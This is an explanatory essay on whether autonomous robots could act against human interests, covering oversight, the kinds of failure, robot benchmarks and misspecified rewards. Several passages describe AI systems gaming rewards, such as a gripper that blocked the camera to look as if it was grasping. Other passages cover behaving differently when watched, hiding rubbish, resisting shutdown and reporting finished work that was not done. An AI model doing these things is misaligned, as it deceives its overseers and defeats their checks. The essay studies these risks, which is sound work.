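# Could autonomous robots make decisions against human interests? The evidence from current AI and robotics

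## What the claim says and what would make it true

An autonomous robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and chooses physical actions without a person approving each one. Driverless taxis fit this description, as do some warehouse vehicles and household cleaning robots. A familiar worry is that such machines could make decisions against human interests and hurt people once large numbers of them act by themselves. A "decision" here means that software selects one of several movements the machine could make, such as braking instead of steering, whether or not the machine has a mind.

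*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes the current generation of robots as an overlap between industrial robots, many of which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents such as virtual assistants, many of which can reason about a task but have no body. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (Sinha, Dixit et al., 2026) describes a robot that takes an instruction in ordinary language, combines it with sensor readings and acts on the world. The same robot might fold laundry, repair a car and look after a sick relative, and according to the paper, it is infeasible to list in advance everything that common sense forbids such a robot to do.

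Stated as an argument, the claim needs five premises:

1. Some robots choose physical actions without a person's approval.
2. Some of those choices diverge from human interests.
3. Nobody corrects the divergent choice in time.
4. The machine can do physical harm.
5. People deploy such machines widely.

The first four are enough for a single injury. Wide deployment determines how many injuries occur and whether they happen one at a time or together.

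All five conditions must hold for the same kind of machine, so evidence that one kind is widespread can't be combined with evidence that another is strong. The roboticist Rodney Brooks notes in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. Those robots are autonomous and widespread, and they can invade someone's privacy (Sinha and colleagues cite a Roomba that recorded a woman on the toilet in 2020), but a small vacuum cleaner has little force with which to injure anyone. A factory arm has plenty of force but typically repeats a fixed program.

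The word "could" also makes the claim easy to defend but not very informative. In *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio makes a much larger claim, about AI systems that might harm a large fraction of humanity, and he grants that showing people could build such a system does not show that they will. The same is true of robots. There is little doubt that a robot could hurt someone through its own choice, so most of the disagreement is about how often, how badly and by what route.

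### Who is placed to stop the action

Autonomy comes in degrees. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), the international standard for robotics terms, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy". It defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. Under this standard, a remote manipulator that a person steers throughout is a "robotic device" rather than a robot.

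A second set of terms describes the person's position. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) used them to sort robotic weapons by the amount of human involvement, and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) finds them still in use in American defence policy. They apply equally well to civilian machines.

With a *human in the loop*, the machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it, as when a surgical robot waits for the surgeon's command before each movement. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The warehouse robots made by Brooks's present company, Robust AI, fit this description when staff are watching them. They drive themselves with no remote operator, and anyone nearby can redirect them by grabbing the body or handlebar. With a *human out of the loop*, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time,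 as when a driverless taxi brakes for a pedestrian.

The taxi also shows why these labels apply to individual actions rather than whole machines. Brooks points out that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has three separate groups of people supporting its cars. Customer agents take calls from passengers, a second group can send a car commands (to ignore a traffic light that has lost power, for instance), and gig workers shut doors that passengers have left open. A stationary car can wait for their help, but nobody can step in when a car has one second to brake, so the human is out of the loop for that action.

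A robot can have a human supervisor and still lack effective oversight. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a human on the loop if the supervision is limited enough, and it cites a US Army lawyer's warning that oversight fails when the operator is "merely a rubber stamp". The premise that nobody corrects the machine in time therefore depends on what the supervisor can see, how long they have to react and whether the command to stop works.

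### Three ways a decision can go against people

"Against human interests" covers three quite different things.

One way a robot can act against human interests is by making a mistake while pursuing the right goal. Perlo and colleagues imagine a humanoid that puts a full glass of milk on a tilted table because its software does not predict that the glass will probably break. The mistake can also be in the movement. In an example from Sinha and colleagues, a robot correctly plans to pick up a bag of chips but crushes the chips in its grip.

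A robot could also act against human interests by faithfully pursuing a wrong or incomplete goal. It does what its instructions or training specify, but the specification leaves out something people care about. This is usually called a misspecified objective. Sinha and colleagues observe that "clean the kitchen" includes an unspoken expectation that the robot will not mix bleach with ammonia. In Bengio's much more drastic example, an AI system told to fix climate change designs a virus that decimates the human population, because the instructions were not clear enough about what counted as harm.

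The bleach case is near the boundary between a mistake and a faulty goal, and an onlooker would see the same fumes either way. If the robot's model of the world lacks the fact that the mixture is dangerous, the robot has made a mistake that better knowledge of chemistry would prevent. That knowledge wouldn't help if the model already contains the fact but the goal gives it no weight, because then the goal is at fault.

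The remaining possibility is that the software has information about what the people in charge want but selects something else. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that sweeps rubbish under the rug, and they raise the possibility of robots that behave differently when people are watching. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the Google DeepMind researchers Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reserve "misalignment" for roughly this kind of case, in which an AI system knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. Their definition of "knowingly" is deliberately broad. It includes an "instinctive" bias left by training and doesn't require any attempt at concealment.

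Researchers therefore use "misalignment" in different senses. For Sinha and colleagues, it covers any robot behaviour that violates people's values when the user meant well, including crushing the chips. Shah and colleagues would call that a mistake instead. Two researchers can therefore agree about what today's robots do and still disagree about whether any of them are misaligned.

The distinction matters in practice because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering (testing, staged deployment, and "shields" that check an action before the machine takes it) to work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones. A system that acts against known wishes is harder to test because it may behave well when someone is checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records that AI models now more commonly distinguish test settings from real use, which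 can make tests less reliable.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of their plan because they consider mistakes much less likely than misuse or misalignment to cause severe harm, meaning harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity. That reasoning needs adjusting for robots. A robot that runs over one pedestrian causes far less harm than that, but it still acts against one of the most basic human interests.

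### No malice needed, and how misuse differs

A robot can act against human interests in any of these ways without hating anyone or being conscious. It can make a mistake because it predicts wrongly or moves clumsily. It can pursue a wrong goal because the score it uses to choose actions omits something that matters. Such a score can even lead it to act against known wishes, for example by rewarding a floor that looks clean more than it penalises hidden rubbish.

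The machine does not have to invent its own goals either. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses a scale with three levels: a system that achieves set objectives, a system that also adapts to changes in its environment, and a system that develops its own objectives. Only the last resembles the rebellious robot of fiction, and all three kinds of divergence can occur at the two lower levels. Bengio explains that to reach a goal people have set, a system has to work out intermediate steps, which are in effect new goals, and some of these steps help with almost any goal. Staying switched on is one of them, so Sinha and colleagues write that even an agent with benign goals has an incentive to do so.

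A common objection is that AI lacks true goals or sentience. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts in a Delphi study, a survey in which participants see the group's answers between rounds. According to an AI-generated summary of their comments on AI pursuing goals in conflict with human ones, some participants raised this objection, and one traced the harm to "human values imprinted into the model". Even if they are right, a kitchen robot with no true goals can still produce fumes that poison someone. The objection does weaken predictions that depend on sustained, strategic pursuit of an aim, but those are a small part of what the five premises allow.

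Misuse is harm that a person orders or causes the robot to do. Sinha and colleagues describe a range, from a user who tries a mildly unsafe request to see whether the robot complies, to an attacker who writes instructions for targeted damage. To separate misuse from the other cases, we can imagine replacing everyone who instructs or tampers with the robot with someone well-meaning and competent. Misuse then disappears, but mistakes, wrong goals and actions against known wishes can all remain.

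Real events can combine misalignment and misuse. Shah and colleagues mention a misaligned AI system that recruits a malicious person to help it. But the categories deserve separate treatment, partly because reducing one risk can increase the other. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. This might apply to robots, since one that reliably does what its user wants is safer with most users but more dangerous with the few who intend harm. The paper also argues that some approaches to alignment avoid this tradeoff in principle.

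### Grades of evidence

Each premise can have strong or weak support, and discussions of robots often run the two together. Four grades keep them apart.

- It has happened in the world. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after AI-controlled robots arrived in workplaces. Even this grade needs care, since a rise after the robots came in does not show that the robots' own choices caused it.
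- Researchers have reproduced it in tests. Perlo and colleagues also describe experiments in which researchers "jailbroke" robots that run on language models, meaning that they got round the safety rules. These experiments demonstrate misuse, and they say little about what the same robots would do under a well-meaning owner.
- It follows from a known mechanism. Robots that learn in simulation often behave differently in a real room, a difficulty known as the reality gap. Anyone who understands the gap can expect accidents from it without having seen the particular accident.
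- It is conjecture. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot with hard tasks might seek to upgrade its own computing power. The reasoning is coherent, but they offer it as a possibility and report no robot that has done it.

Each grade rates the evidence for a premise about a particular machine. If a chatbot resists correction in a laboratory, that is test evidence about the chatbot. For a robot that uses the same model to plan its movements, the result is only evidence of a mechanism by which the robot could resist correction, until someone runs the test on the robot. The argument requires all its premises to be true at once, so it is only as well supported as its weakest premise.

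### Where the experts stand

Researchers who expect a loss of control focus mainly on the software. Bengio argues that a sufficiently capable goal-directed system whose goals do not strictly include human well-being could do catastrophic harm, and that it would not need a robot body because it could do great damage by manipulating people. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend a similar view of future "(robotic) AI agents". Adewumi and colleagues conclude that no AI system should operate at the highest level of autonomy without responsible human oversight. These are mostly arguments about future systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 it judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation.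 Some of the Delphi participants thought the outcome unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others thought it implausible with current architectures.

Many roboticists consider the hardware much less formidable. Brooks, writing in mid-2026, dismisses much of what companies show as "humanoid theater", filmed in homes with wide clear walkways and no people around. He knows of no solid, repeatable demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) also points readers to his essay on why today's humanoids will not learn dexterity. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review lists other obstacles: training data for robots is scarce compared with the text available to language models, and humanoids are expensive and use energy inefficiently.

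This scepticism is a reason to doubt that robots will be widely deployed or carry out elaborate schemes, but a robot too limited to scheme can still be heavy enough to break someone's leg. In a press profile on Robust AI's website, Brooks says he would not go within three feet of a humanoid, because the powerful mechanics that make it useful also make it dangerous when it loses its balance.

A third group expects people to order robots to do harm long before robots choose to do it. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, concentrates on states, groups and individuals who hijack other people's robots. Perlo and colleagues likewise see the immediate danger of deliberate harm in commercial robots that someone has jailbroken. Bengio partly agrees, because he thinks the fastest route to a rogue AI is a person building one on purpose.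 The reasoning is persuasive, since a machine has much less to do when a person supplies the intention and the plan. But it compares misuse only with deliberate-looking action by the robot itself and leaves out mistakes, which require neither malice nor advanced intelligence and can happen as soon as a robot starts work.

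## How an autonomous robot decides what to do and how reliably it succeeds

How often a robot makes such mistakes depends on the software between its sensors and its motors. Newer robots can take instructions that nobody prepared them for, while a factory arm repeats a fixed program. In *AI robots can go rogue*, the Oxford researcher Barez (2026) gives the example of telling a robot to clean up a spill in the kitchen. The robot has to interpret that particular room and plan on the spot. It does this with a foundation model, a large AI model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

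### From an instruction to a movement

Suppose someone gives this instruction to a household robot with wheels and two arms, each with a simple gripper. Its software has to go through five stages: sensing, estimating the scene, planning, applying a policy and controlling the motors.

A robot's sensors turn the room into numbers. Cameras typically deliver about 30 images a second, sensors in the joints report the angle of each arm, and some robots also carry lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Nothing in this raw output marks which pixels are water. Sensing fails when the signal is poor, for instance because an arm blocks the camera or glare hides the puddle. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a chance reflection can cause the same failure as an attacker's laser.

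The software uses these readings to estimate what is in the scene and where, such as a puddle half a metre from the fridge, a cloth on the counter and a toy on the floor. A neural network usually recognises the objects, and the software updates the estimate as new images arrive. The typical failure at this stage is misidentifying an object or misjudging its position. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in charge of a wheeled robot and found that they often failed to tell stairs from ramps.

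The planner uses the instruction and the scene to produce a sequence of steps, such as "fetch the cloth, wipe the puddle, check the floor". It runs at the start and again whenever a step ends or goes wrong. Planners that are large language models are slow. In *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026), language models chose up to 40 movements per trial, and a trial took several minutes. A planner can fail by leaving out a step or by choosing one that is dangerous in that room, such as wiping around a live extension lead.

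The policy is the learned rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does next. It takes the current step ("wipe the puddle") and the latest images and joint angles, and outputs a short series of target positions for the arms and grippers. It has to run much faster than the planner. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one from the humanoid maker Figure that runs 200 times a second. A policy can carry out a sensible plan badly, by reaching slightly to one side of the cloth or closing the gripper too late.

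Motor control converts the target positions into electric current, often around a thousand times a second. It can miss its target because the hardware is imperfect. For example, robot arms sag under their own weight, which Leet and colleagues list among the imperfections that caused problems for every model they tested. Motor control also doesn't account for the purpose of a movement, so it will move the robot to a bad target as accurately as to a good one.

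Then the loop starts again with new images, and the software has to judge whether the step worked. This judgement is unreliable too. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports a comparison of thirteen automatic detectors that look for failures in images of a robot's work. The best had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing scores 0.5. A robot with such a detector could easily leave a floor wet and report that it had finished.

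According to Feng and colleagues, failures in one part of the system usually spread to others. If the scene estimate puts a puddle in the wrong place, the robot will wipe dry tiles even if its plan is sensible and its movement smooth. The same error about the position of a person's hand would be more serious.

### Three ways to build the software

Engineers can fill these stages in quite different ways, and their choice affects how well anyone can foresee what the robot will do.

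In the most traditional design still in use, a neural network recognises objects and hand-written rules decide what to do about them. A rule might tell the robot to stop if a person is within two metres. Programmers can read the rules and test them one at a time, so most of the uncertainty is in the recognition. For example, in *Project Fetch* (2025), a team at the AI company Anthropic trained a network to spot a green ball so that a robot dog could walk to it. The detector worked well in testing but struggled at first when the ball lay on green artificial grass. The design's other weakness is that the rules cover only the situations their author thought of, and too many different situations arise in a kitchen for anyone to anticipate them all.

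A vision-language-action model replaces most of the chain with one foundation model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers train it mainly on demonstrations. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks (2025), in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, quotes at length, describes the usual procedure. A person steers the robot by teleoperation (remote control) through an activity of 10 to 30 seconds and repeats it hundreds of times. The recording pairs what the cameras showed at each moment with the movement the operator made. Training then adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, to make the error

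average over all recorded moments of | network's movement − operator's movement |

as small as possible. The exact measure of error varies between models, but the principle is imitation. (Robots can also learn from a score instead of a demonstration, and the score brings problems of its own.)

Nobody can list in advance what such a model will do, because its behaviour comes from billions of weights acting together, not from lines of code that deal with puddles or cats. The only general way to learn what the model does with a given image is to run it on that image, and a camera can produce far more images than anyone could test. If a new kitchen resembles those in the demonstrations, the robot's movements will probably resemble the demonstrated ones, but in an unfamiliar kitchen the network still outputs some movement, which is hard to predict from the demonstrations. Barez concludes that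 no factory test can predict what the model will decide when the robot encounters a novel object. This is right about individual decisions, though a large enough test can estimate how often the robot fails in conditions like those tested.

The remaining design uses a general language model as the planner and gives it a set of ready-made skills. In SayCan, an early system of this kind described by Li and colleagues, the language model rates how well each skill's description fits the instruction, and a separate learned function estimates how likely the skill is to succeed from the robot's present position. The system multiplies the two ratings, and the robot executes the skill with the highest product. In an example with invented numbers, a robot is told to clean up a spill. "Pick up the cloth" might fit the instruction well (0.6) but be unlikely to work from across the room (0.2), which gives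 0.12. "Drive to the counter" fits less well (0.3) but is almost certain to work (0.9), which gives 0.27, so the robot drives first. In a later variant, Code as Policies, the language model writes a short program that calls the skills, which a person can read, store and correct.

When a planner chooses from a menu of skills, developers know every movement the robot can make, but they don't know when or in what order the planner will use them. Barez points out that pouring boiling water involves the same tilt and flow whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. A developer could test the pouring skill thousands of times without learning when the planner will call it.

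Commercial robots often mix the designs. Sharrock and colleagues write that Figure and Google DeepMind use a language model to plan and a vision-language-action model to control movement. They add that companies choose fairly small language models for planning, partly to avoid delays. In 2026, several research groups instead removed the trained policy and had a large general model choose each arm position directly.

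### Project Fetch

Anthropic's robot-dog experiment shows how fast general models have improved at one part of this work. In August 2025 the company split eight researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams of four. Only one team could use Anthropic's model Claude. Each team had to connect a computer to a four-legged robot's camera and lidar, write a program for steering it, track its position, detect a beach ball and make the robot fetch the ball by itself. Neither team managed the last step. Anthropic had tested its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, on the same tasks beforehand without human help. The model got stuck on connecting to the robot.

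In phase two of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the programming tasks in June 2026 with Claude Opus 4.7 and no human team. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot, typed the opening prompt, and approved commands and each move to the next task. On the four tasks that both human teams had finished, the model took 9 minutes 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team with Claude and 361 minutes for the team without it. Including a fifth task that only the Claude team had finished, the model averaged 12 minutes 7 seconds over three trials, compared with that team's 264 minutes. The model wrote 1,045 lines of code, compared with the Claude team's 10,309.

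It still could not bring back the ball. Its programs walked the robot round behind the ball and lined it up to push the ball towards the starting point, but they controlled the pushes poorly. With practice, the human participants using a hand controller learned to notice when the ball had rolled off course, relate the error to their last command and correct the next one. The programs they wrote also failed, although a colleague with more robotics experience later wrote one that worked.

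The speed-up is impressive, but it was in writing software for a robot that could already walk. Ilie and colleagues acknowledge that no task involved low-level robot control, which is harder. The human times come from two small groups of novices on a single day, and the company was testing its own product. A person also had to approve the model's commands. The result does show that connecting a language model to an unfamiliar robot, which the best Claude model could not do a year earlier, now takes minutes. More people can therefore build an autonomous robot, and with less knowledge of robotics.

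### Language models in charge of robots

*Butter-Bench*, from October 2025, tested the planning stage almost in isolation. Sharrock and colleagues used a small wheeled robot without arms, so that errors in handling objects would not affect the results, and gave it six tasks related to delivering butter to someone. Each AI model tried each task five times. The best, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a completion rate of 40%, while three people operating the same robot through a web page averaged 95%.

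The models did worst on tasks that required paying attention to people. When the recipient had moved away from the place marked on the map, every human operator noticed and asked where he was, but none of the models did. The models waited for him to confirm that he had taken the butter in 10% of trials, compared with 67% for human operators. In one run, the model Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later. These mistakes are harmless with butter, but a robot carrying something hot or heavy also needs to detect where people are and whether they are ready.

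Those models are now a year old, and the newest ones have little trouble with simple instructions. In October 2026, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four current models on the same simulated tasks in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*. On following instructions, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99%, Claude Opus 5.5 97%, GPT-6.1 Sol 96% and Gemini 4 Argon 86%. On general manipulation (grasping, pouring, inserting and so on), the four scored between 39% and 47%, while the trained robot policies at the top of the leaderboard scored 63% to 66%. On cleaning a desktop, the task most like cleaning up a kitchen spill, the four scored between 5% and 20%. The tasks didn't test for the social failures, so these scores don't show that those failures have gone away.

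Zhang and colleagues' results appear to contradict this. In their simulated test of 42 tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 22.5% of the time and beat all 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard, the best of which reached 19.3%. But Astra's lead came from tasks that depend on meaning, such as arranging numbers or sorting objects by description. On precision tasks it succeeded 4% of the time, compared with about 20% for the best trained policy. The models showed the same strengths in both tests, but the tests weight those strengths differently. The result also doesn't extend to language models in general, because the slightly older GPT-5.5 succeeded in under 1% of trials with the same controls.

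Because simulations differ from real rooms, the physical tests by Leet and colleagues are stronger evidence. They had nine models control a real two-armed robot in six tabletop tasks, with 20 trials per task. The strongest models had mean scores of 45% to 48%, which include credit for partial progress, and the robot rarely finished a whole task. The weaker models often closed the gripper without grasping anything. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 64% of attempts, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger models. When a strong model scored badly, it had usually made an error it could not undo, such as knocking an object off the table, bumping a safe shut too early or squeezing a pen lid so that it shot out of reach.

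Scores in this test doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. That trend covers only four months, and a score of 48% can double only once more because the maximum is 100%. The scores may also contain errors. An instance of GPT-6 Astra, one of the models under test, graded the camera footage, and automatic graders make a fair number of mistakes when judging footage of robots.

Success also varies widely with the task and the help a model gets. In *Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, which could call ready-made skills, solved 71.7% of 700 simulated problems. In *OpenRUA* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote code to control simulated robots and succeeded 99% of the time on one standard benchmark, but only 28.1% of the time on unfamiliar kitchen jobs with several parts. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three leading models failed every task in its main test,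 and that the best of them, Claude Opus 5.5, completed 32% of an easier set.

### Trained policies in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Vision-language-action models do best on tasks close to their training data, but they can fail even at tasks they were trained on. In *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026), one such model succeeded in 92.5% of attempts at short, familiar tasks on a physical robot arm. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) tested π0.5, a widely used model, and found that it took meat off a grill in every attempt but never fit an object onto a square peg, although it had seen both tasks in training. On tasks it had not seen, its success rate averaged about 24%.

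Even modest changes to a task can make a robot succeed less often. *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026) trained several policies on 50 demonstrations each. Their success rates fell clearly when the objects and positions changed, even though the demonstrators had deliberately varied the positions. Showing the robot a video of a person doing a new task seems to help. In *Zero-WAM* (2026), a model that learns from such videos succeeded in 47% of attempts at seven unseen simulated tasks, compared with 17% and 11% for two other models.

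The nearest thing to a public test in unfamiliar homes is *HEIR* (2026), which used realistic household scenes. Without further training, openly available robot models failed so badly that the researchers considered a direct comparison uninformative. After further training, three systems picked up an object and put it in the right place in 68%, 60% and 37% of attempts on a real robot. These figures are rough because each system made only 60 attempts. The task is also one of the simplest in a household, and a job like cleaning up a spill involves many more steps.

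Long jobs make this worse because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds independently with probability *p*, a job of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*. A robot that gets each step right 95% of the time therefore finishes a ten-step job about 60% of the time. In *MemoryVLA++* (2026), a simulated robot completed the first of five consecutive tasks in 95.6% of runs and all five in 76.1%. If the tasks were independent and each as reliable as the first, it would have completed all five in 80% of runs. For π0, an older model, the rate fell from 93.8% to 59.9%, compared with 73% under the same assumptions. The measured rates are plausibly lower because a slightly botched step leaves the scene in an unfamiliar state, which makes the next step harder.

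### The dexterity objection

Rodney Brooks thinks the present approach will not fix these weaknesses, at least for humanoids. In a September 2025 essay, he argues that for machine learning's successes in speech recognition, image labelling and language models, engineers first built ways of preparing the raw data that preserved what matters to people, such as the frequency bands in speech. They could do this because people had long experience of recording and transmitting sound, pictures and text. No comparable technology exists for touch. Companies such as Figure and Tesla were planning to train humanoids largely on video of people's hands, which does not record force.

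Brooks notes that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, roughly 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. In one laboratory film, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and needs about four times as long. Robots in current demonstrations have little or no sense of touch and a precision of perhaps 1 to 3 centimetres, which is enough for folding towels. Brooks also suspects that robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. The policies they learn map the present sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. In a February *Fortune* article, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Brooks considers the idea of humanoids as all-purpose assistants "pure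 fantasy thinking".

Much of the 2026 evidence fits his account. The language models fail at precision and contact, and the flying pen lid shows what can happen when a robot can't feel how hard it is squeezing. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics*, success also fell as the number of joints rose, and two of the three models scored nothing with humanoids. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded with a humanoid only at football, where the robot kicked the ball while falling over. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026), the same model completed 87 of 182 manipulation tasks and none of the eight tasks that required sitting down.

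Other results suggest that robots can sometimes work around the missing sense. In one test by Leet and colleagues, robots had to stack bowls with walls so thin that the gripper gave the same reading whether it held a bowl or nothing. The five better models lifted the gripper and looked, and each stacked the bowls in at least 70% of trials. The four weaker models succeeded in at most 25%. The same paper describes an experiment by Jia and colleagues in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded at least 80% of the time in seven of eight set-ups, on tasks that included folding towels and assembling parts, though it needed tens of minutes to do so. In Brooks's example, the woman with numb fingertips also lit the match eventually, though she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand.

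So touch probably matters a lot for speed and delicacy, but less for whether a robot can do simple household work at all. Brooks's narrower claim, that humanoids will not soon match human hands, still stands in 2026. The most successful physical tests used two-fingered grippers on fixed arms, and none came close to what a nurse or a factory worker does. His ten-year forecast is harder to assess because the fastest recent progress came from general language models, which his essay treats as a success in another field rather than a way to control robots.

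### Whether a clumsy robot is a safer one

Robots with low skill cannot carry out elaborate schemes. Their low skill also tends to keep them in laboratories and pilot projects, where there are fewer people to hurt and someone is usually watching.

Accidents require much less. When Zhang and colleagues moved GPT-6 Astra from the simulator to real arms, they had to stop the tests because the model repeatedly ordered unsafe movements, some of which damaged the hardware, though nobody was injured. They judged that the model had interpreted the tasks more reliably than it had executed them safely. During *Butter-Bench*, a model tried to warn its users about a staircase by driving closer to photograph it, but steered so poorly that the robot went over the edge. In the first round of Project Fetch, the Claude team told its robot dog to walk at one metre per second for five seconds when the other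 team's table was less than five metres away. An organiser grabbed the robot and switched it off in time. The robot did exactly as instructed, but the mistaken command would have been harmless if the robot had been able to recognise people and stop for them.

A falling humanoid is dangerous because of how it balances. According to Brooks, today's two-legged robots stay upright by pumping energy into stiff legs, and in a fall that energy swings the legs into whatever is in the way. Mass grows with the cube of height, so a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and at the same speed its limbs carry eight times the energy. Walking safely past a half-size model is therefore little evidence that a full-size one is safe. Brooks advises staying at least 3 metres away from a full-size humanoid when it is walking.

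Greater skill should make each of these accidents rarer, but it also removes the main reason for keeping robots away from people. Sharrock and colleagues argue that a model with a perfect score on their test would make widespread deployment feasible, and that the stakes would then be much higher. The total number of failures can rise even as the failure rate falls. In a hypothetical example, a laboratory robot that attempts 100 tasks a day and fails at half of them produces 50 failures a day, most of them in front of a researcher. A million household robots that each do ten tasks a day and fail once in a thousand tasks would produce 10,000 failures a day. Most would be dropped cups and wet floors, but they would happen in people's homes, with no engineer nearby and sometimes with a child in the room.

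## How a robot's goal can differ from what people want

A more skilful robot is less likely to drop a cup, but it can still fetch the wrong cup or carry the right one along a dangerous route, depending on its goal. A learned robot's goal comes from training rather than from a written statement. During training, an algorithm adjusts the robot's policy to minimize or maximize a number that may only partly reflect what people want.

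### How training gives a robot a goal

Imitation, the main way in which vision-language-action models learn, means searching for the weights θ that

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ‖²

N is the number of recorded moments, and Σᵢ adds up the results for all of them. At moment i, xᵢ is the information available to the robot (camera images, joint angles and the instruction), yᵢ is the movement the demonstrator made, and π(xᵢ; θ) is the movement the policy makes when its weights are θ. The double bars denote the distance between the two movements, and squaring it makes large errors count for more.

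The formula compares only movements, not the reasons for them. Suppose that in every recording the demonstrator is told to put the cup on the left, and does. A policy that has learned to put the cup where the instruction says would then get the same score as one that has learned to put it on the left.

Reinforcement learning replaces the demonstrator with a reward. The robot makes many attempts, usually in simulation, and training makes the movements that earned a high reward more likely. The aim is to find the weights θ that

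maximise E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

In this formula, sₜ is the state of the world at step t, aₜ is the action the policy takes, and sₜ₊₁ is the state that follows. R is the reward function, which turns these three into a number, and Σₜ adds up the rewards over all the steps of an attempt. E is the average over all the attempts that a policy with weights θ might produce. (Many versions also shrink later rewards so that they count for less.)

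Developers often use both methods, starting with demonstrations and improving the result with reinforcement learning. The formulas represent what people want only through the demonstrations yᵢ and the reward R, so training does not supply anything those leave out. A robot that uses a general language model as its planner also inherits what that model learned elsewhere, including any tendency to exceed its instructions.

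### Misspecified objectives

Suppose a hospital rewards a delivery robot for the number of deliveries it makes per hour. The robot can take route A, through a service corridor, or route B, which is quicker but crosses a busy waiting area. People value an hour of the robot's work at the number of deliveries minus twice the number of near-collisions.

| Route | Deliveries per hour | Near-collisions per hour | Robot's reward | Value to people |
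|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 − 2 × 0 = 10 |
| B | 12 | 3 | 12 | 12 − 2 × 3 = 6 |

The robot picks route B because it earns a reward of 12 there and only 10 on route A, although people would much prefer route A. The robot makes this choice without malfunctioning, because its reward leaves out near-collisions.

The obvious fix is to subtract a penalty w for each near-collision. Route B then scores 12 − 3w, which is less than 10 whenever w is more than two-thirds, so even a rough guess at the penalty would correct this choice. But the penalty applies only to near-collisions that the robot detects. If its sensors miss people who approach from behind, a route with many such encounters loses no points for them.

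A more capable robot can also do worse under the same faulty reward. Suppose a third route allows 14 deliveries but causes 8 near-collisions, so people value it at −2. A robot with a poor route-finder might never find this route, but a robot with a good one would choose it.

### Reward hacking in robots

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns a high reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. A well-known case dates from 2017. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes training simulated robots without a hand-written reward. People compared pairs of short clips of the robot, and software learned a reward from their choices. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. The researchers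 solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

Human evaluators are slow and expensive, so robotics researchers increasingly use vision-language models to score a robot's behavior. These reward models make errors too. *RoboReward* (2026) tested a range of them on recordings of real robots and found that none did well across all the tasks. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) found that a model can also give the same movement a different score when someone rewords the instruction.

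Such errors can change what a physical robot learns. In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a robot arm that initially succeeded at a task 20% of the time. With their own reward model, also called Robometer, the success rate rose to 85% within 45 minutes. With the RoboReward model it reached only 55%, because that model often gave the highest possible score when the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each result comes from only 20 trials, and the team was comparing its own model with a competing one.

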